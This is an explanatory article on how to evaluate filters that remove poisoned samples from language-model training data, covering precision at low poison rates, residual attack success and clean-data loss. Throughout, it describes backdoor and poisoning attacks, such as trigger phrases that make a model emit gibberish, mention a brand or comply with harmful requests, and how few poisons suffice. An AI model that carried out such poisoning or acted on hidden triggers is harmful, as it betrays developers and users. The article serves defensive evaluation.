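# Evaluating poisoned-sample filters: precision at low poison rates, residual attack success and clean-data loss

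## What a poisoned-sample filter does and how it is scored

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples, called poisons, so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

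Developers of language models scrape much of their text from the open web, and for later stages of training they often collect examples and ratings from large numbers of strangers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists all of these sources as routes for poisoning. It adds that developers can try to filter out the poisons, but that finding them in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

A poisoned-sample filter gives each training example a suspicion score and removes the examples past some threshold. A simple test is to plant poisoned examples in the data, run the filter, and count how many it finds. But because poisons can make up a tiny share of the data, a filter can score very well on the usual measures and still leave a working backdoor, discard a lot of good data, or both.

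### A poison in fine-tuning data and one in preference data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of inputs paired with good answers. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a harmless version of an attack on translation data. In 1% of the sentence pairs, the source text contained a rare string of letters and the translation contained an unwanted sentence, such as "Get out of my way!". After fine-tuning, the attack worked on 91.8% of test inputs containing the rare string.

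Preference data instead pair each user query with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training pushes the model towards responses like the chosen one. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) edited some of the chosen responses to mention a brand, such as Tesla, and put a short everyday phrase in the query as the trigger. Read alone, such a response is a reasonable answer that happens to name a car company. The team poisoned 3% of a public dataset this way and compared each resulting model with one trained on clean data. Averaged over four brands and political topics, the trigger raised mentions of the target by 0.67 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on which of 22 models they trained. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of their clean counterparts.

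### From score to removal

A poisoned-sample filter scores every training example and drops those whose scores fall past a threshold set by the developer or an automatic rule. The developer then trains on the remaining examples.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, scores each training example by its gradient, which is the adjustment that example would make to the model's weights during training. The score measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the adjustment spreads over different directions, because the researchers found that poisons tend to produce more dispersed gradients than clean examples do. The program then plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for the low point between a clean hump and a poisoned hump, and removes every example that scores above that point. If it doesn't find two humps, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

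Other filters remove a fixed number of examples. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that ranks preference pairs by how strongly each could influence training and discards the top K.

Filters differ mainly in what they score:

- Perplexity and loss measure surprise. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text, as it might around a stray trigger word, and loss does the same job for an answer given its question.
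- Word-frequency methods look for vocabulary that turns up too often. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compare word counts in the suspect data with counts in a reference dataset, while Chen and colleagues group responses by their wording, since poisons that carry the same planted sentence bunch together.
- Clustering and spectral methods use representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each text. Clustering looks for a group that sits apart from the rest, and spectral methods look for examples that lie far out along the directions in which the data vary most.
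- Gradient and influence methods ask what an example does to the model. GradSentry is one; influence functions, which Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, adapts for this purpose, estimate how much a training example changes the model's predictions on test inputs.
- A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether it looks suspicious or unfit for training. The instructions can be general, covering safety and relevance, or can describe a particular attack.

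All of these depend on poisons differing from clean data in the way the score measures, but sometimes the difference is reversed. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones. The attacker's text was more fluent, so a filter that removes high-perplexity examples would tend to discard clean data first.

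Scores also differ greatly in how long they take to compute. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a million examples would take roughly 6 to 14 hours. Li's method took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on one GPU, with a much smaller model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a million would take more than five months on the same hardware.

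### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 are poisons. The poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisons, is 0.025%, well below the rates in the experiments above. The developer's filter flags 96% of the poisons and 1% of the clean examples. Each example then falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged and removed | Kept for training |
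|---|---|---|
| Poison | True positives (TP): 240 | False negatives (FN): 10 |
| Clean | False positives (FP): about 9,998 | True negatives (TN): about 989,752 |

The filter catches 240 poisons and misses 10. It also flags about 9,998 clean examples, many times the number of poisons it catches.

Here, a "clean" example is one that no attacker has touched, whatever its quality. Draganov and colleagues ran a language-model judge on a standard backdoor dataset, and it removed every example that carried the trigger, along with 6.0% of those that did not. The clean examples it removed were objectionable in their own right, and a developer might have been glad to lose them, but they still count as false positives because the filter is scored on finding poisons.

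### The measures

The common measures all come from those four cells. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the standard formulas:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of poisons that it flags |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of clean examples that it flags |
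| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged examples that are poisons |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all examples | Share of examples that it sorts correctly |

Accuracy is the least useful of them, because it can rank a filter that flags nothing above one that catches most of the poisons. In the running example, a filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.975%, since it classifies every clean example correctly. The filter with 96% recall scores only about 99.0%, because its false alarms outnumber the poisons.

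*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisons among 5,040 clean examples, in which the anomaly detectors flagged 2% of the data. Most of the configurations caught no poisons. A detector that flags only clean examples at that rate still has an accuracy of about 96%. The paper instead reports precision, recall and F1, which are all zero for such a detector.

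Recall has the opposite weakness, since a filter can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. An early version of Li's method nearly did this. On 1,000 examples with a poison rate of 3.3%, it had perfect recall but only 3.5% precision, so it flagged about 940 examples. Li's later version, which flags an example only when several different tests agree, reached 100% precision with 91% recall.

F1 combines precision and recall, but it gives equal weight to a missed poison and a needless removal, which rarely matter equally for a security filter. Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters gradients, on a question-answering dataset called WebQA with a poison rate of 10%. In one of the attacks, GradSentry caught every poison and scored an F1 of 71.5%, while GraCeFul missed more than a tenth of the poisons and scored 93.9%. These scores imply that almost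 everything GraCeFul flagged was a poison, against only about 56% for GradSentry. Which filter is better depends on what the missed poisons do and what the lost data were worth, and F1 doesn't measure either.

Each of these measures describes a filter at one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives 0.5.

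McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the same quantity in another form that is handy for filters:

AUROC = 1 − average FPR, with the threshold set at the score of each poison in turn

Suppose there are three poisoned examples, and 0%, 1% and 20% of the clean examples score above them, respectively. The average is 7%, so the AUROC is 0.93.

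An AUROC below 0.5 means that the filter tends to rank clean samples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084 for a high-perplexity filter on three tasks. In the two lowest cases, perplexity separates the two groups well, but the poisoned samples tend to have the lower perplexity. According to the paper, removing low-perplexity samples instead might work, but a defender who does not know the attack would have to guess which direction to use.

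The paper also reports that, with the false-positive rate (FPR) capped at 5%, the filter's recall was 2.8% on one task and zero on the other two. A pair of figures like this, recall and FPR at the threshold in use, is the filter's operating point. In the running example, it is 96% recall at 1% FPR.

### What an evaluation has to find out

The four cells describe how the filter sorted the data, but the developer cares about the final model. An evaluation must therefore measure what the filter caught, what effect the missed poisons still have, and what was lost by removing samples.

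The first needs only the labels and the counts. The second requires training a model on the filtered data and testing it for the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often a trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour when tested for it. Residual attack success is the ASR of the model trained on the filtered data.

Counting the missed poisons is a poor substitute for that test, as two results for GraCeFul show. On WebQA it missed more than a tenth of the poisons, yet the retrained model's attack success rate was zero. On a sample of 10,000 translation pairs, Chen and colleagues found that it caught 49.3% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% without any filter.

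Filtering has two downsides. Clean-data loss is the number and kind of clean examples the filter discards, and utility loss is the resulting fall in the model's ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues also tried ONION, a perplexity method, on their full translation data. It caught all the poisons and reduced the attack success rate to zero. But it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples, and the model's translation score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.4 to 47.3.

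A fall like that might come from having less data or from losing particular kinds of data. Matched random removal helps separate these causes. The evaluator deletes the same number of examples at random, retrains and compares the results. The comparison also checks whether the filter's score helps identify poisons. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as random removal would have.

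Few tests cover all of this, but Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) come close in *TraceGuard*, a study of image-text data. Across 19 attack set-ups, their filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. When they trained on the remaining data, the residual attack measure was at most 1% in 13 set-ups and higher in the other six. They also ran controls that removed equal numbers of examples, and tested the filter on data with no poisons, where it still removed clean examples.

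## Choosing the poison rate for the test

Anyone testing a filter has to decide how many poisoned samples to plant. Most published tests poison at least 1% of the data. Attackers may need far less, and a filter that finds nearly every poisoned sample at a 5% poison rate may find few or none at 0.01%.

### How many poisons an attack needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. That would make large datasets fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean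 data grew.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio of data to model size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

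Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was just as vulnerable, even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean text.

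The same team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. Attack success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

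"Little effect" is not quite none. For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted this formula, where *n* is the number of training examples and *b* the number of poisons:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so extrapolating far beyond that range would be unwise.

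The number of poisons needed also depends on how the developer trains the model, so neither 250 nor 50 is a universal threshold. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

The study by Souly and colleagues has two larger limits. It covered simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples to teach. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation of those stages, attack success on one pretrained model fell almost to zero.

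*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a fuller test of survival. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens at a poison rate of 0.1%, then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Attack success after the three stages was 22.5%, 24.2% and 20.0%, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. This was a single training run. If the 0.1% refers to tokens, the attacker planted about 240 times as much text as in the 250-document attack, so we can't infer from this result whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would have survived. This question matters less to someone filtering fine-tuning data, since there is less later training that could remove a backdoor.

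### The rates at which researchers test filters

The table sets some recent tests of language-model filters beside the GPT-3.5-turbo attack.

| Test | Training examples | Poison rate | Fewest poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues | 3,401 to 5,000 | 10% by default, 1% to 90% in a sweep | about 34 |
| RFTC, by Chen and colleagues | 10,000 in the sweep | 1%, 2% and 5% per trigger | about 100 |
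| Li's influence-function method | 1,000 | 3.3% | 33 |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | 5,140 | 1.9% | 100 |
| For comparison: the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, by Souly and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.05% to 9% | 50 to 90 |

Chen and colleagues test their filter, RFTC, against a word attack that uses three trigger words, each paired with its own planted sentence. The stated poison rate seems to apply to each trigger word separately, which would make the total rate three times as high. At a stated rate of 1%, the filter's first stage flagged every poison and 14.9% of the clean examples, and had an F1 of 0.29. These results are consistent only if poisons made up about 3% of the data. The same calculation gives about 3% for the full translation dataset, so the attack described earlier as poisoning 1% of the sentence pairs probably poisoned three times as many.

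The poison rate in the training data can also differ from the rate in the detection test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* poisoned 5% of the training data but scored the filters on equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, a poison rate of 50%. This is reasonable for estimating recall and the false-positive rate, but precision computed this way would be far too high for any real dataset.

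The smallest poison counts in the table, 33 to 100, are realistic because they are close to the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a working fine-tuning attack. But the four filter tests use too little clean data, so even their lowest poison rate is forty times the 0.025% in the running example.

### Why recall at 5% may not hold at 0.01%

An evaluator can use the recall and false-positive rate measured at a 5% poison rate to compute precision at 0.01% if the filter scores each example on its own and uses a fixed threshold. A language-model judge that reads one example at a time works this way, because its verdict on a poisoned example doesn't depend on how many others there are.

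Many other filters compare examples with one another. RFTC first runs each question through a small reference model and sets aside the examples whose answers differ a lot from the model's. It then groups the set-aside answers by wording, keeps the group whose answers are least alike as clean, and discards the rest as poisons. Chen and colleagues tested the grouping step alone and the whole filter on 10,000 translation pairs, at three stated poison rates. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a particular sentence structure.

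| Trigger | Measure | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Grouping alone, recall | 99.7% | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| | Grouping alone, false-positive rate | 23.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Whole filter, recall | 65.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Pair of interjections | Grouping alone, recall | 67.8% | 33.1% | 97.8% |
| | Grouping alone, false-positive rate | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Whole filter, recall | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
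| Sentence structure | Grouping alone, recall | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| | Grouping alone, false-positive rate | 43.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | Whole filter, recall | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

Testing the grouping step only at a 5% poison rate would show almost perfect recall and no false alarms, but at 1% the step flagged between a quarter and almost half of the clean data.

The low recall figures are all close to one-third or two-thirds. The word and interjection attacks each had three triggers with three different planted sentences, so the step most likely missed whole groups of samples that shared a trigger. A recall of 65% would then mean that the filter removed two of the backdoors almost completely and left the third almost untouched, which is much worse than missing a random third of the samples for each.

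The number of poisons seems to matter as well as the rate. At a stated rate of 1%, the whole filter caught 65.4% of the rare-word poisons in the sample of 10,000 but more than 95% in the full dataset, where each group had many more members.

GradSentry avoids part of this problem because it scores each example's gradient separately. Averaged over four datasets and four attacks, its recall was 100% at every rate from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was 82.4% at rates up to 5% and 98.8% at rates above 50%. Because recall was constant, the difference in F1 comes entirely from false alarms. Zhao and colleagues contrast GradSentry with CUBE and GraCeFul, which cluster examples and did much worse at low rates because sparse poisons don't form a stable cluster.

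GradSentry sets its threshold from the peaks in the distribution of scores across the whole dataset. Fifty poisoned examples among 5,000 (1%) can form a visible peak, but a hundred among a million (0.01%) probably would not, and GradSentry would then use its default threshold. A sweep whose lowest poison rate is 1% is therefore weak evidence of how well that default works on a large dataset.

When a filter trains a model on the suspect data, the number of poisons also affects the scores. One of the filters in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* fine-tunes a model on the data for two epochs and flags examples with high loss. By then the model had learned the attack so well that the poisons had lower loss than the clean examples, and the AUROC was 0.029 on one task and zero on two others. With far fewer poisons, the model might not learn the attack in two epochs, so their loss could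 stay high and the same filter might correctly rank them as more suspicious than the clean examples.

### TraceGuard's sweep

The clearest example of recall changing with the poison rate comes from outside language-model training, in TraceGuard, the filter for image-text data. It uses representations from pretrained models to compute six measures of how each image-text pair relates to the rest of the dataset. One tests whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, another detects phrases that recur across the dataset, and a third tests whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit better with the texts of similar images.

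The program combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then tries removal fractions from 1% to 70% to find a cut-off that separates examples with high counts from the rest. Finally, it may revise the selection, for instance by selecting every example that contains a suspicious phrase. The program doesn't need the poison rate as an input, but nearly every step depends on the make-up of the dataset.

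Li and colleagues varied the poison rate for four attacks. When 20% of the data were poisoned with one of them, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the dataset, including every poisoned sample. At the four nonzero rates they tested below 5%, it caught no poisoned samples but still removed 10% of the data each time, all of it clean.

The poison rate can't be the whole explanation, though. In the main experiments, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison even though poisons made up only about 0.3% of the dataset, judging from the published removal figures. The researchers also mixed several attacks into one dataset, with 600 poisons among 100,000 examples. TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poisons when one other attack was present, but less than 1% when three others were. Changing the pretrained model that reads the images and text could also cut recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%.

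A higher poison rate doesn't always improve recall either. On another of the four attacks, recall was 100% when 10% of the data were poisons and 3.4% when 20% were. With a filter like this, a good result at one rate is weak evidence about any other, and the tester can't assume that the error will be in a particular direction.

### Rates per example, per document and per token

The 0.00016% poison rate in the pretraining experiments is a share of tokens. Most fine-tuning papers report a share of examples, which can differ widely from the share of tokens for the same dataset.

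Poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset would hold 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.0001% of them. Their share of tokens would be higher because they are longer than average.

When an attacker alters only part of each example, the poisoned share of tokens is smaller than the poisoned share of examples. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues took sequences of 2,048 tokens, inserted a trigger and replaced the 300 tokens after it with a German translation. If 1% of the sequences are poisoned this way, only about 0.15% of the tokens are part of the attack.

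Recall, false positives and the poison rate should all be counted in whatever unit the filter keeps or removes, such as whole documents. In preference data that unit is normally the pair, even if the attacker changed only one of the two responses. For pretraining data, the poisoned share of tokens is also worth reporting because document lengths vary so much.

The tester should report the number of poisons actually planted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) notes that the true poison rate in its experiments can differ slightly from the requested one because the program inserts whole sequences. The difference is negligible with thousands of poisons but could matter with a hundred.

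### Which conditions to test

Three kinds of test between them cover most of what a developer needs to know.

Testing the filter on a dataset with no poisons is useful because the developer usually doesn't know whether an attack has taken place, and a filter that always removes something will damage clean datasets too.

**A fixed, small number of poisons in a growing amount of clean data.** This is the condition missing from most published tests. For fine-tuning data, 100 and 250 poisons are sensible starting points:

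| Clean examples | Rate with 100 poisons | Rate with 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.025% |

The poisons should stay the same from row to row, so that only the clean data changes. The added clean data should come from the same sources as the original, since a filter might otherwise pick up the difference between sources. Copying examples to reach a million is a bad idea, because the duplicates would form their own clusters.

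At each dataset size, the tester should first confirm that the attack works without a filter, because a low attack success rate on a very large dataset could be due entirely to dilution. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models on poisons that taught them to answer Michael in German. With 1,500 poisons, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, the effect weakened once a training batch held less than one poison on average. Some attacks depend more on the share of poisons than on the count, and those need a separate check.

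Small counts also make recall uncertain. If a filter catches 95 of 100 poisons, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 89% to 98%, assuming it catches or misses each one independently. The RFTC results suggest that filters can miss whole groups of poisons at once, which would make the real uncertainty larger. It is better to repeat the test with several random draws and triggers, and to report recall separately for each trigger.

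Testing at the customary poison rates of 1% to 5% makes it possible to compare a new filter with published ones. It also helps explain failures. If a filter catches poisons at 5% but misses the same kind at 0.01%, it can recognise them in principle, and the tester can look for the step that fails when they are rare. That step might be the choice of threshold in GradSentry or the grouping in RFTC. If the filter also misses them at 5%, diluting them with more clean data is unlikely to reveal much.

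## Working out precision and the number of false alarms

Precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisons, depends heavily on the poison rate. A filter with the same recall and false-positive rate on two datasets can flag mostly poisons in one, while about 98% of the examples it flags in the other are clean.

### Deriving the formula

Let *p* be the poison rate. A randomly chosen training example is a flagged poison with probability *p* × TPR, because it has to be a poison and the filter has to catch it. It is a flagged clean example with probability (1 − *p*) × FPR. Every flagged example is one or the other, so:

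precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the running example, with 250 poisons in a million examples, 96% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the top of the fraction is 0.00024 and the bottom is about 0.01024. Precision is therefore 2.3%, or 240 poisons among about 10,238 flagged examples. If 5% of the examples were poisons, the same filter would have a precision of 83%.

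The formula is easier to use as odds, the number of poisons per clean example:

odds after flagging = odds before flagging × TPR / FPR

The filter in the running example has a true-positive rate 96 times its false-positive rate. The dataset has one poisoned example for every 3,999 clean ones, so the flagged examples include 96 poisoned for every 3,999 clean, or about 1 for every 42. At a 5% poison rate, the dataset has one poisoned example for every 19 clean ones, and the flagged examples include about 5 poisoned for every clean one.

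For half of the flagged examples to be poisons (even odds), the ratio of recall to false-positive rate has to be 3,999. At 96% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.024%, which is 240 false alarms among almost a million clean examples. The table gives the precision for other combinations, all at 96% recall.

| Poison rate | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
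| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.8% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.025% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 19% | 71% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 49% |

At high recall, precision is close to 50% when the false-positive rate equals the poison rate. Raising recall further barely increases precision. If the filter in the running example caught all 250 poisons, its precision would rise only from 2.3% to 2.4%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

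### The base-rate fallacy in computer security

The argument comes from intrusion detection, the automatic search for signs of an attack in a computer system's logs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that only 0.002% of the records are relevant. Even if a detector flagged all of these and only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. Cutting recall from 100% to 70% would lower precision only from 67% to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of intrusions was a guess.

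The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds a discussion of how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

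Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm, and found that it was close to 100%. The equivalent figure for a poisoned-sample filter is also high, but it is less reassuring. In the running example, about 99.999% of the examples the filter keeps are clean, but 99.975% were clean before filtering. Ten poisons are still in the data, and the success of many attacks depends on the number of poisons.

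In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list ten common mistakes in machine-learning security research, including ignoring the base rate when interpreting results. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, and there are 100 harmless cases for each attack. The detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, although its ROC curve looks excellent (the next section explains why). They also surveyed researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 77% of those who replied agreed that this mistake is common in the field.

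Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warn that both can mislead when the test set contains too many examples of the rare class. Filter tests often have this problem. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, the filter in the running example would have a precision of 99%.

For such cases they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a detector's decisions match the true labels. This coefficient also depends on the poison rate, so it doesn't solve the problem here. For the filter in the running example, it would be 0.89 when 5% of samples are poisoned and 0.15 when 0.025% are. It is better to put the recall and false-positive rate from the test into the formula with a realistic poison rate, provided that both stay the same when poisons are rarer.

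### Checking a published precision figure

The first version of Li's influence-function detector for instruction-tuning data flagged almost everything. Two later versions had precisions of 66% and 100%.

The attack in Li's experiments replaces people's names with "James Bond" and labels the text as positive, whatever its real sentiment. To find the poisons, Li first estimates each training example's influence on a set of test inputs, then reverses the meaning of those inputs, for instance by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the front, and estimates the influence again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, because an example that made the right answer more likely for the original input makes it less likely for the reversed one. The model has learned from a poison to connect a name with a label, and reversing the rest of the sentence leaves that connection intact. Li therefore looks for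 examples whose influence is strong and stays the same.

With only one such transformation, far too many clean examples fitted this description. The later versions use six transformations of three types: changing words, such as substituting antonyms; rephrasing the whole sentence, such as turning it into a negative question; and changing the grammar. The voting version flags an example only if it stands out under more than one type. The variance version flags the examples whose influence varies most across the six, on the theory that each transformation interacts differently with the trigger. That theory is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a poison's influence stays the same.

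Li tested all three versions on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, of which 33 were poisons. These counts are worked back from the published percentages:

| Version | Flagged | Poisons caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | about 940 | 33 | 3.5% |
| Six transformations, variance | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Six transformations, voting | 30 | 30 | 100% |

The first version was almost worthless, since its precision was 3.5% and flagging examples at random would have given 3.3%. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Li describes a run with one transformation that flagged 653 examples, including 23 poisons. Its precision is also 3.5%, but it can't be the same run, because it didn't catch all of the poisons. The voting version's accuracy is reported as 95.0%, but three errors in 1,000 would make it 99.7%.

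The two better results might not hold on a large dataset. The variance version flags a fixed share of the data, apparently the top 5%. In the running example, it would flag 50,000 of the million examples, and at most 250 of those could be poisons, so its precision could not exceed 0.5%. The voting version raised no false alarms among 967 clean examples, but its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would make its precision there about 7%.

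### When filtering raises the poison rate

If a filter flags a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisons, TPR/FPR is below one and filtering raises the poison rate in the remaining data. A study of pretraining data shows that this can happen with filters that developers use for other purposes.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected output from Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. They ran the text through the quality classifier used to build DCLM-baseline, a public pretraining dataset whose builders kept web pages that scored above a threshold. 
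The Poison Fountain text passed that threshold 42.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for real English pages from a raw web crawl.

Treated as a poison filter, the classifier flags 57.4% of the poisoned pages and 88.8% of the clean ones, so a poisoned page is 0.65 times as likely to be flagged as a clean page. The odds of poison among the pages it keeps are 3.8 times as high as before filtering. Filtering a crawl with a poison rate of 0.025% would raise the rate to about 0.095%.

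The filter still removes more than half of the poisons. But a developer who needs a fixed amount of text will crawl more pages to replace the rejected ones, and the finished dataset would then contain almost four times as many poisons as an unfiltered dataset of the same size.

This result is for the classifier alone. In the full DCLM-baseline process, only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text survived, mostly because an earlier rule requires most words to contain a letter. Much of this text imitates technical documentation, and the rule also removes real technical documentation.

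The answer also depends on which clean data the evaluator uses for comparison. The process behind FineWeb, another public dataset, kept 13.0% of the Poison Fountain text and 8.7% of the raw crawl, so it seems to raise the poison rate when the comparison is the whole crawl. However, only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. The process kept 33.2% of the pages that passed the language check, so it lowered the share of poison in the English text. The false-positive rate and the starting odds therefore have to refer to the same clean data.

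Zhang and colleagues found that the filters used for StarCoder2, a public code model, removed 6.4% of the Poison Fountain code and 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The ratio of these rates is only slightly above one, so removal is only weak evidence that a file was poisoned.

### When precision is the right number

If the filter deletes whatever it flags, the effect of low precision depends on how useful the lost data were, which a later section covers. Precision matters more directly when someone has to read the flagged examples, trace an attacker or accuse a contributor.

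Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, gives a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, which is a useful starting point for estimating how long it takes to review flagged examples. Erbacher calculates that, at this rate, a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would need almost 37,000 analysts on each shift if 0.37% of its data packets set off false alarms. The 10,238 flagged examples in the running example would take 853 hours, or about 21 working weeks, which is three and a half hours for each poison found. A short question and answer may be quicker to judge than a network alert, but even at one a minute the work would take 171 hours.

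A developer who only wants to know whether an attack has taken place can read far less. A random sample of 100 flagged examples has about a 91% chance of containing at least one poison. Without the filter, the developer would have to read about 9,500 random examples for the same chance. A filter with 2.3% precision can therefore still be very useful, provided that the developer recognises a poison on sight. That may be hard if the poison is, for example, an otherwise sensible answer that mentions Tesla.

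Reviewers would normally start with the most suspicious examples, where precision tends to be higher. Li also tested the one-transformation method on school mathematics problems with a 1% poison rate. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisons, but only 11 of the top 50 and 15 of the top 100 were. If people will review the ranked examples, a test should report precision for the number they will read.

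Accusing a contributor of poisoning calls for much stronger evidence. The best anomaly detector in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* had a precision of 36.9% when nearly 2% of the data was poisoned, so more than six in ten of the examples it flagged were clean. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest contributor who supplies 100 examples has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged, if the false alarms are independent.

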